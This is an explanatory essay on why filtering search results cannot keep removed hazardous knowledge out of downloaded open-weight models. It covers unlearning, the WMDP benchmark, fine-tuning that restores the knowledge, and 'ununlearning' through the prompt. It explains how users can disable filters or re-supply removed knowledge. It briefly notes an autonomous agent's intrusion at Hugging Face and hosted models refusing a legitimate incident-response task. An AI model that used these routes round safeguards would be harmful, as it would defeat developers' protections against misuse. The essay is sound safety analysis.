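# Why filtering search results cannot protect open-weight models whose knowledge was removed

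## Open weights, search tools and the removal of knowledge from models

Developers use knowledge removal as a safety measure to try to make a large language model unable to answer questions on a dangerous subject, such as making biological weapons, while it still answers questions on everything else. The measure matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer has no control over the copies. But many models now work with a search tool, which can fetch from the web the same facts that the developer removed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the search results, but people who run a downloaded copy decide for themselves whether to filter anything.

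### Weights and context

A language model can draw a fact from its weights or from its context. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set them by training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, they run the model over a vast collection of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Many of the facts in that text end up encoded in the weights, so the finished model can produce them without a document in its context. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data and changes the same weights.

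The context is the text that the model receives when it answers: its instructions, the user's question, any attached documents and the results of any tools. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines it as the sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) that goes into the model for one run. Every model has a context window, a hard limit on the length of that sequence. Nothing in the context alters the weights, so if the software leaves an attached report out of the next run, the model loses the facts it got from the report. Researchers call what the weights encode parametric knowledge and what the input supplies contextual knowledge, as in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025).

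Retrieval means fetching documents from the web or a database and placing them in the model's context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its usual name. They took a language model with 400 million parameters and coupled it to the December 2018 text of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million passages of a hundred words each. For every question a separate program, the retriever, picked out the few passages that matched it best. The software then joined each passage to the question and fed the two together to the model. In simplified notation:

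p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the passages the retriever picked. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to the passage. The second is the probability that the language model produces that answer from the question and the passage together. The language model's weights affect only the second factor, where the passage is input, just like the question.

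On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the coupled system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time. The best model in the comparison that answered from its weights alone, which had 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6%. Lewis and colleagues called these two conditions "open-book" and "closed-book", and later tests of knowledge removal use the same terms. A closed-book test gives the model only the question, while an open-book test also gives it a passage that contains the answer. The team also updated the system's knowledge by replacing its index of documents. The system still drew on its weights, however, and answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the right answer.

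Search tools do the same with the live web. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested the safety of several common arrangements. In the simplest, the software sends the user's question word for word to Google and passes the results to the model, which writes the answer. A model with tool calling writes its own queries, receives the results and can search again, up to a fixed limit. A "deep research" system splits the question into several, searches on each, and searches again if the findings look insufficient. According to the survey of earlier work in *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), developers first got models to issue their own queries by prompting and fine-tuning, and later by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

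The search stack is the software that sends the model's queries, collects the documents and passes them back. A retrieval filter is a check within the stack that blocks hazardous documents before they reach the model, and whoever runs the stack decides whether to include one.

### Two ways of taking knowledge out

Developers usually guard against dangerous questions with refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to decline them. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal, can still extract it. Knowledge removal is meant to eliminate the knowledge itself.

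In pretraining data filtering, the developer leaves documents on a topic out of the training data so that the model never learns their content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) scanned every document for a list of suspect terms and, in the less strict version of their procedure, used a small classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to drop. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights until it no longer shows the knowledge, typically through further training on one set of texts to forget and another to retain. In the broad sense, an unlearned model is one that lacks the knowledge through either method.

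Filtering the training data and unlearning both have problems. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain from scratch. They also cite evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, which makes unlearning difficult.

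Exact unlearning, the ideal case, produces a model that behaves identically to one that never trained on the removed data. To check for it properly, a researcher needs that other model for comparison. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a score from MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning methods, that uses a model retrained without the removed texts as its reference. A score near zero is good, and a large positive or negative score means that the method removed too much or too little. Retraining a large model is expensive, though, and developers use unlearning to avoid that expense.

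### What an open release hands over

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places model releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API), which some providers also let customers use for fine-tuning. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, so anyone can run the model themselves, study it, alter it and pass it on. The training data and code often stay private, which is why the report distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. Open-weight releases considerably benefit researchers with small budgets and people who want to adapt a model to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own devices.

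A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer screen questions and answers, watch for misuse or enforce its terms of use as a provider can. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can ship filters along with open weights but that any user can trivially disable them, a judgement that also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Users can also tamper with safeguards inside the weights by changing the downloaded model's weights or internal activity, for example through further training. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

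A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which it published with open weights and which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who has saved a copy can keep running it or upload it elsewhere, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

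Removing knowledge changes the weights themselves, so a downloaded copy has no separate filter that a user could switch off. But the developer has to complete the removal before releasing the weights, and it has to withstand whatever users later do to the model or connect to it.

### The WMDP benchmark and its two threat models

Researchers need a test of whether removal has worked, and on dangerous subjects the test must not itself give instructions for causing harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that has become standard. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Its 1,520 biology questions test factual knowledge in areas such as virology, the history of bioweapons and research on viral vectors (viruses that carry genes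 into cells). Later copies are somewhat smaller. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, uses about 1,270 biology questions.

The questions are harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote them about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous material, and two other specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private check. The two models they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the proxy looks reasonable, at least for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test.

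Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They do not take a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires. A model can also score above chance by exploiting the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

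Together with the benchmark, Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). They gave the original model pairs of prompts, one describing it as a novice in a field and the other as an expert, and recorded the difference between the patterns of internal activity that resulted. CUT then fine-tunes the model to minimise a two-part quantity:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

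The forget term pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous texts in the novice direction. The retain term penalises any change in its activity on harmless texts, here Wikipedia articles, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above guessing. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. The model also lost some related knowledge that was not a target, as accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 56.6% to 27.7%.

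Li and colleagues designed their unlearning method for models served through an interface. In their main threat model (an account of who the attackers are and what access they have), the provider removes the hazardous knowledge before serving the model, and attackers see only its outputs. Attackers may try jailbreaks or fine-tune the model through the API. After fine-tuning, the provider can run the unlearning again before serving the result. Vetted professionals could still get access to the unrestricted version. Li and colleagues tested an automated jailbreak on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It got answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. Two prompts are thin evidence, but the results suggest that unlearning can help protect a hosted model against jailbreaks.

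In an appendix, Li and colleagues test the case where the developer publishes the weights and an attacker fine-tunes them directly. They applied CUT to Mistral-7B, a smaller model, and then fine-tuned it on one of their cybersecurity text collections until the training error levelled off. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was the harmless or the offensive collection. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that their method does not stop people from restoring hazardous knowledge to open models, and left the problem to future work.

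That result dates from 2024 and covers one method and one small model, with no tests on biology. O'Brien and colleagues have since found that models trained on filtered data withstand far more fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is a laborious way to give a model a fact, and there are others. Anyone with a downloaded copy can connect it to a search engine without changing the weights. Li and colleagues ran their accuracy tests closed-book, so the scores measure only what a model can answer from its weights, with no document in the context. It is unclear what removal achieves when the user's search tool supplies a fact that the weights lack.

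## A retrieval filter in a hosted service and in a downloaded copy

Whether removing knowledge from a model still works when the model has a search tool depends on who runs the tool. In a harmless, invented example, the potters of a town called Kellmoor make a blue glaze from copper and ground mussel shells. A developer treats the recipe as hazardous and removes it from a model, which then fails closed-book questions about it. The recipe is still on a museum's website, which the developer doesn't control.

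### The question in a hosted service

In the hosted version, a user opens the provider's app and asks what gives Kellmoor pots their colour. The question goes through eight steps.

1. Account check. The user signs in. The provider decides whether to serve the account and which tools to switch on for it.
2. Input filter. The provider's software checks the question before the model receives it. The provider sets the rules, and this question passes because it does not ask for a recipe.
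3. Model. The model receives the question together with the provider's instructions. The recipe is missing from its weights, so it produces a search query instead of an answer. The provider chose both the weights and the instructions.
4. Search query. The provider's search stack sends the query to a search engine. The provider picks the engine and can block queries, but the engine's operator controls the ranking and the museum controls its own page.
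5. Retrieval filter. The stack collects the museum's page and a travel blog. The provider's filter blocks the museum's page, which contains the recipe, and passes the blog, which only praises the colour.
6. Model again. The context now holds the question and the blog. The model answers that the pots are famous for their blue and that it found no account of the glaze. The provider controls which texts get this far.
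7. Output filter. The provider's software checks the answer, which gives it a second chance to catch the recipe if step 5 missed it.
8. Log. The provider stores the exchange. It can use the record later to correct a filter or close an account.

The user controls only the question and any attachments. A user who already had the museum's page could paste it into the question and bypass the retrieval filter, but the text would still have to pass the input filter, which the provider also runs.

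Real services use similar layers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports that production systems run a guard model alongside the main model to check each prompt before the main model receives it and each reply before the user does. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company first runs small, fast classifiers to find content that may be about biology, and a slower reasoning model then compares that content with a written policy. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

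The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimates that skilled attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. But a host that discovers a successful attack can change the filter for all its users at once.

### The same question on the user's own machine

A user who has downloaded a model's published weights may not need expensive hardware to run it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of its two open-weight models runs with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also trained both models to use a browsing tool that can search and open pages, and published basic software to run the tool. Whoever writes the system prompt, the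 standing instructions at the start of the context, can turn browsing on or off.

On this machine the user is also the provider. There is no account to check, and no input filter unless the user installs one. The user writes the model's instructions and picks the search engine. The model produces the same query as before, and the search stack collects the museum's page. Nothing blocks the page, so the recipe enters the context and the model can repeat it. O'Brien and colleagues found that models answer questions on a removed subject when the context contains the answer. No output filter checks the reply, and the only log is a file on the user's disk. If the software came with a retrieval filter, the user can switch it off, and the developer will not find out.

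In a similar case from July 2026, hosted safeguards blocked a text that a self-hosted model processed, although the case involved neither removed knowledge nor a search tool. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attacker and first tried leading models behind commercial interfaces. The services refused the requests, which contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face blamed safeguards that treated the material as offensive. The team then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, which it ran itself. Hugging Face later recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that organisations also have a vetted self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models reject.

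### The argument from control

The comparison supports a short argument:

1. A retrieval filter protects against a person only if that person cannot remove it or go round it.
2. Whoever runs the search stack can remove the filter.
3. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the search stack.
4. Therefore a retrieval filter does not protect against anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

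*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise argues that checks on a model's inputs and outputs cannot constrain malicious users who have direct access to the model. For the same reason, Casper and colleagues omit content filters from their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models.

Even a filter that never made a mistake would not protect a downloaded model, because the user could leave it out. How the knowledge was removed does not matter either, since a model that never trained on the recipe and a model that unlearned it would both get it from the museum's page. Some researchers hold that unlearning achieves its purpose only with a filter on the model's context. If they are right, an open-weight release lacks a necessary part of the safeguard.

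The third premise needs some qualification, because the largest open-weight models need more than a home computer. Three of the five models in *Exstill*'s comparison, among them Kimi K3 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, do not fit on a single B300, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors. But people can also run downloaded weights on rented cloud machines, where they still choose the software. The cost limits who can run these models without a filter, but it does not return control to the developer.

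The first premise is more open to dispute, because a filter that anyone could remove may still provide some protection by stopping the many people who never try to remove it.

The argument also doesn't establish how much harm an unfiltered search does. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues remark that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model probably adds little in such cases.

### Publishing a filter with the model

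A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text. The model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI describes it as a tool for checking user messages, model replies and whole conversations. A company could also use it as a retrieval filter by running fetched web pages through it and blocking the ones that break the policy.

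OpenAI says, however, that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's verdicts. The company also acknowledges that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples sometimes do better. So even a home user with no bad intentions has a reason to leave the filter out if they want quick answers.

Releasing an open-weight model with a separate filter publishes the filter's weights too, which creates a further weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. The same should be true of filters. An attacker could privately study the published filter for gaps that also exist in a hosted service built on it.

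A developer could avoid a separate filter by training the main model not to use hazardous passages, but users can tamper with that training.

A licence could require users to keep the filter on, but it cannot prevent a private user from running a copy without it. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy, while Meta attaches stricter conditions to its Llama models. Such conditions have some force against companies, which have a reputation and assets to lose.

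Enforcement would also be difficult. Casper and colleagues discuss statistical methods that infer whether one model derives from another, which could help a developer enforce its licence on models in circulation. But those methods examine the model, and the search stack is separate software. If two users run identical weights, one with a retrieval filter and one without, comparing the weights would not reveal which of them uses the filter. A model with licence restrictions still counts as open-weight, although it is usually not open source.

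### Hardware locks, split models and encryption

Other methods make the user depend on something besides the downloaded file. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) studies ways of tying a model to particular machines. One makes the weights incompatible with quantisation, which stores them at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Another ties the model to measurable properties of a chip, such as the number of clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. The paper reports that these methods add negligible overhead and make models much less usable on unauthorised hardware.

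They aimed to protect companies' intellectual property, and they accept that someone could still use a stolen model after major adjustments. Such a lock would not enforce a retrieval filter, because it restricts which machines can run the model and has no effect on the text in its context. The owner of an authorised machine could still supply the museum's page. To enforce the filter, the developer would need hardware that ran the model only with an approved search stack. Casper and colleagues doubt that even ordinary hardware locking is practical for most developers, because it requires specialised, secure equipment, and they expect it to be useful for safety only in niche applications.

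In split inference, the user's machine runs some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation) and a server runs the rest. The user cannot get an answer without the server, so the developer can check accounts and cut people off. Whether it can also filter what the model receives depends on the design. Some research on split models aims to hide users' inputs from the developer, which would also prevent it from blocking the museum's page.

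Attackers can also try to reconstruct the missing layers or train a replacement to imitate them. They succeed easily when the model is small and the hidden part is a small fraction of it. Nobody yet knows how much harder this becomes with very large models. The model also runs more slowly, because the machine and server must exchange data for every token it produces.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the exclusive ability to encrypt inputs for it, which users would have to request through an interface. In principle, the developer could then filter web pages, because the model could not process a page that the developer refused to encrypt. But Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and the smaller gpt-oss model has about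 21 billion.

Casper and colleagues state that deployments with hardware locks, split inference or homomorphic encryption are not open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. They treat all three as possible intermediate stages that let a developer watch how people use a model before publishing its full weights. A filter that depended on one of these methods would last only until the full release.

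A permanent lock would also take away some of the benefits of open weights. For example, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers could not use a model that required it to send every input to the developer for encryption.

It seems that a developer can keep a filter in place only by holding back something that users need every time they run the model, because users who have everything they need can run it without the filter.

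### Careless users, honest companies and determined attackers

A removable filter still works when the people running the model want to keep it. Suppose a company builds a homework assistant for schools on an open-weight model and keeps the filter on so that the assistant does not give pupils dangerous recipes. The pupils cannot turn the filter off because the company runs the search software, so for them the assistant is a hosted service.

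The company also has reason to check web pages because they can contain hidden instructions that hijack the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *Exstill* cites a test in which an estimated 8.5% of such attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, over fifteen attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor.

OpenAI designed its open-weight release, gpt-oss, with such companies in mind. It says that in some contexts developers and businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. It published a "model card" for gpt-oss rather than its usual "system card" because other organisations would build the systems around the model and make their own safety decisions.

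Filters that are on by default also affect careless or curious users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. But one capable person can package a model with an unfiltered search tool and share it, so other users don't need the skill to remove the filter themselves. People already share models fine-tuned to drop their safeguards.

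*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring models in use, verifying facts about them and enforcing rules. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them, but they were ready only against users of low or medium capability and only with the cooperation of the deployer, the party that runs the model. The paper distinguishes the deployer from the developer, the end user and the person who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. When somebody runs a downloaded model at home, the same person can fill all of these roles except developer, leaving no independent deployer to enforce anything.

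The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. They cover only commercial providers. Ansari treats local use of open-weight models as a gap in that coverage, where controls that depend on a platform are less effective.

A filter bundled with a downloaded model therefore delays a determined attacker only briefly, if at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. Its research priorities for open-weight models include testing for worst-case misuse, such as deliberate retraining, and tools that trace harmful models to their origin.

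### Other companies that host open-weight models

Some people use an open-weight model without downloading it, through a hosting company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. These customers are in the same position as users of a developer's own service, because the host controls the accounts, the filters and the logs. But the developer does not control the host, which can use stricter filters than the developer would, or none.

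In its model catalogue, Microsoft offers the filter model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, as a separate product from the gpt-oss models, which it recommends for other applications. Customers supply the filter's policies themselves. Microsoft may well apply other safeguards to gpt-oss by default, but a customer has to choose to add this one.

Even a careful host may not control the retrieval filter, because the customer's software often does the searching and sends the pages to the host along with the question. The customer is then responsible for the retrieval filter, and the host can check only the inputs it receives and the outputs it returns.

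The compute rules that Ansari reviewed do not require hosts to filter. The EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and a voluntary British code all set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, but none imposes duties on those who run one. Some researchers want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari thinks the idea also applies to running models but is harder to carry out there. Training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while a host may receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can look for another or download the weights.

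### Databases for trusted users

Besides making jailbreaks harder, removing knowledge from a model could let a host control who gets it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the provider could put dual-use knowledge, which can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes, in a database that the model can access only when it is working for a trusted user. This would rely on the model's ability to use information in its context, which is a weakness in a downloaded copy.

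In the pottery example, the provider would remove the recipe from the model and store it in a private database. When a museum conservator signs in with a verified account, the provider gives the model a tool that searches the database, so it can use the recipe to help with a restoration. Other users get the same model without the tool.

With a database, the provider would not need the separate unrestricted model that Li and colleagues had in mind for vetted professionals. It could withdraw a user's access by switching off the tool, correct an entry without retraining the model, and record which entries the model fetched for each user.

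The arrangement depends on the account checks, so someone who stole the conservator's password would get the recipe. Other users' web searches would still need a retrieval filter. The conservator might also get a weaker assistant. Casper and colleagues found it plausible that a model without knowledge of a subject is worse at searching for information on it, as human non-experts are, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

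Publishing the weights would not by itself give anyone access to such a database. If a museum kept the recipe only on its server, someone with a downloaded model would still need the museum's permission to search it. Gated databases could therefore protect knowledge that is not public, whichever model people use. They would not protect the Kellmoor recipe while it is on the museum's website.

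## The 2024 argument that unlearned knowledge can return through the prompt

In the short paper *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that unlearning can control what a model learns in training but cannot stop it from picking up the same knowledge again from its context. They concluded that removal needs a filter on the context. They called it ununlearning when someone uses the prompt to teach the model what it had unlearned or never learned.

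The argument concerns developers who want a model to be unable to do something, such as help with weapons. It does not cover privacy, the original purpose of unlearning. A man who has his address removed from a model loses no privacy if he later types it into a prompt himself. But if a developer removes a weapon recipe and a user pastes it back in, the model can again help with the weapon, which the developer wanted to prevent.

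Unlearning changes only a model's weights, but Shumailov and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean any information available to the model, including what its weights encode, what the user types and any documents it can retrieve.

### Tigers and zebras

The paper divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, which the model takes as given, and theorems, which follow from them. The example has six axioms (Ear, Eye, Tail, Big, Striped and Gallops) and three theorems:

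- Cat = Ear + Eye + Tail
- Tiger = Cat + Big + Striped
- Zebra = Big + Striped + Gallops

Suppose a developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has Big and Striped because it needs them to reason about zebras. A user can restore the removed concept by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developer could also remove Big and Striped, but then the model would get worse at reasoning about zebras.

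Shumailov and colleagues think the same could happen with chemistry. A developer may want a model that helps pupils with chemistry essays but cannot help anyone make a bomb. If the developer removes everything that explains the word "bomb", a user could still describe a bomb's properties under another name, and a model that retains enough chemistry might work out the rest.

In both examples the user supplies a definition and the model does some reasoning, whereas repeating the Kellmoor recipe from a web page takes no reasoning.

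### The claim in symbols

The informal claim is:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

M is the original model, and X̂ ("X-hat") is the material the developer has identified as impermissible. M̂, which the paper also writes as u(M, X̂), is the model after the unlearning method u has been applied. The prompt is the extra context an attacker adds, and ≈ means that the two outputs are roughly the same. So the unlearned model, given a suitable prompt plus the removed material, behaves much like the original model given that material alone. In the pottery example, M could recite the recipe from memory, and M̂ can recite it once the museum's page is in its context.

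The paper uses X̂ loosely, both for what the developer removed and for the input on which the formula compares the two models, and it does not define how close the outputs must be. The claim is only that some prompt will work, so an attacker still has to find one.

### Why a better removal method does not help

Shumailov and colleagues argue that better unlearning methods would not solve the problem, because it would remain even with exact unlearning. The best any method can do is match a model that never trained on the removed data, and even that model can read a sentence about tigers in its prompt and reason from it.

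Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition of unlearning in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They separate it from untraining, which is often also called unlearning but removes only the influence of particular examples. If a model trained on many circles untrains two of them, it still recognises those two, because it learned about circles from the others. Unlearning, in their sense, must use a few examples to remove the whole concept, and the resulting model should match one that never trained on any instance of it.

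That target is more demanding, but meeting it would not block the tiger sentence, because the reference model can still learn from its context. Triantafillou also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and she and her colleagues explicitly treat the limits described there as out of scope.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should instead be reserved for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They stress that the retrained model may still answer questions about the deleted data, for example because the same information appears elsewhere in the training set. They treat stopping a model from helping with weapons as a separate goal that depends on a policy about what the model should do. They class the WMDP benchmark as a test of suppressed capability rather than of unlearning.

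On this view, ununlearning does not show that unlearning has failed, because unlearning was never meant to guarantee that the model would not answer. That seems right by definition, but it does not help a developer who wants to stop the model from answering.

### Removing the building blocks as well

A developer could also remove the facts from which the model might rebuild the target. *Deep unlearning* is the name for this approach, and *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats it formally. Let K be the set of facts that a model knows, R a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from them, which logicians call the deductive closure. To remove a fact k, the developer has to delete a set of facts U such that:

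k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

That is, k must no longer follow from what remains. The set U is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough.

For the tiger, there are several minimal sets of concepts to delete. Deleting Tiger and Striped works, but it damages the model's knowledge of zebras. Deleting Tiger, Cat and Tail also works, and it preserves the model's knowledge of zebras but removes its knowledge of cats. So a developer may have some choice about which harmless knowledge to sacrifice.

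*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) defines a similar "forget-closure" for a scientific result, which includes every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate lemmas that imply it, and the chains of reasoning that could reconstruct it. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), earlier studies found that erased facts can persist through paraphrases and logical associations. The difficulty is tracing a fact back to its supporting premises and deciding which to remove.

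None of these definitions restricts what a user can add to the prompt. If C is the set of facts in the prompt, the model can recover k whenever k belongs to Ω((K \ U) ∪ C, R). This holds for every possible U when C contains k, because the closure of a set always contains the set. When C contains only the missing premises, the model can deduce k again. Deep unlearning therefore prevents a model from deducing k from what it still knows, but it doesn't prevent a user from supplying k or the missing premises.

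### Models that cannot use what they are given

The set notation describes an ideal reasoner that uses every fact in its context, but real unlearned models sometimes don't. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested this on two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, using TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model about invented authors and then make it unlearn some of them. They applied six unlearning methods and asked the models questions about the removed authors, with and without a passage that contained the answer.

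All six methods made the models worse at using the passage. On Gemma, in the main test, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%. RMU, which, like CUT, works by disturbing the model's internal activity on the texts to forget, was among the worst. A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and RMU scored 0.00 on Gemma and 0.05 on Qwen, even though the correct answer was in the prompt. Some of its output was one word fragment repeated over and over.

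This is evidence against the 2024 paper's remark that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. An imperfect method can go too far and leave a model less able to use a text than a model that never trained on it. A developer worried about weapons might even welcome this defect.

The effect would be an unreliable safeguard, though. Peng and colleagues regard it as a fault, because they are concerned with legitimate uses, such as a user asking about their own records. They repaired it by adding a term to the unlearning objective that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the passage is in the context. In all six combinations of three methods and two models, the score with the passage rose to at least 0.95, while answers without it hardly changed. Someone with only the unlearned weights could not copy this repair exactly, because it uses the original model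 as a reference, but they could still fine-tune the model in other ways. The experiments also covered only invented people and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about large models and dangerous subjects.

### Removing information and controlling outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) covers the problem more broadly. Lawyers and policy researchers worked on it alongside computer scientists. Five of the nine people who wrote the ununlearning paper also worked on this one, so its agreement with that paper is not independent support.

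They distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. Retraining without a set of documents guarantees that those documents had no influence on the weights, but not that the model will never produce something similar. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs of him, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces images that resemble him.

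The prompt can also supply part of the missing information. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's data, and a user then types in that person's age and address. The model may combine these details with patterns it learned from similar people and reveal something sensitive about the person's health that the user never mentioned. Bogen and colleagues connect this case with ununlearning.

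The 2024 argument is that users can bring removed information back through the prompt, and that the model might then respond as if nothing had been unlearned. Part of the criticism is that evaluations of unlearning often don't test for this, since many rely on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Another part is doubt that a developer can draw a sensible boundary around a dangerous subject. Someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, but removing all of high-school chemistry would be excessive.

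They acknowledge that unlearning can make some unsafe outputs less likely. They advise policymakers to treat it as one tool among several and to judge developers by whether their efforts were reasonable.

### Continuous filtering and open weights

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning stays effective only alongside "a continuous, active process of suppressing in-context attempts to reintroduce that knowledge". They use "content filtering" to mean input and output filters. A model with a search tool would also need a retrieval filter.

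They do not expect such filters to be perfect. Whether a text is dangerous can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless. A filter that blocks questions about tigers would have to catch "big striped cat" but allow questions about big cats and striped zebras. Teaching the model that some subjects are forbidden would not be enough either, because the developer would have to foresee every harmful use. A refusal can also help an attacker by showing which recipes are worth pursuing.

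Bogen and colleagues also note that a filter needs some information about what it is meant to detect, so a system may still contain information that the developer removed from the model. In a hosted service, that information stays with the provider. A developer who published a filter with an unlearned model might release some of the removed knowledge too.

The 2024 paper mentions open release only in passing. It says developers should take ununlearning into account when they use unlearning to remove impermissible functions, and also for "models openly released". It does not discuss who would run the filter. Bogen and colleagues state more explicitly that open-weight models cannot implement system-level guardrails on their own, so whoever builds on them has to add the guardrails.

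A person who downloads the model can run it without guardrails, so unlearning alone cannot keep that copy from using the removed knowledge if the prompt supplies it. How much work the person has to do first may still matter.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the attacker has the removed material or can get it, because someone has to supply the X̂ on the right-hand side of the formula. The tiger sentence, for example, has to come from someone who already knows what a tiger is. The assumption fails for knowledge that is not public. It is also unclear how much the model adds for a person who already has the recipe. Bogen and colleagues suggest that it could explain details the person does not understand, but they decline to judge whether that is a substantial gain over an ordinary search engine. Finding the right document may also take expertise.

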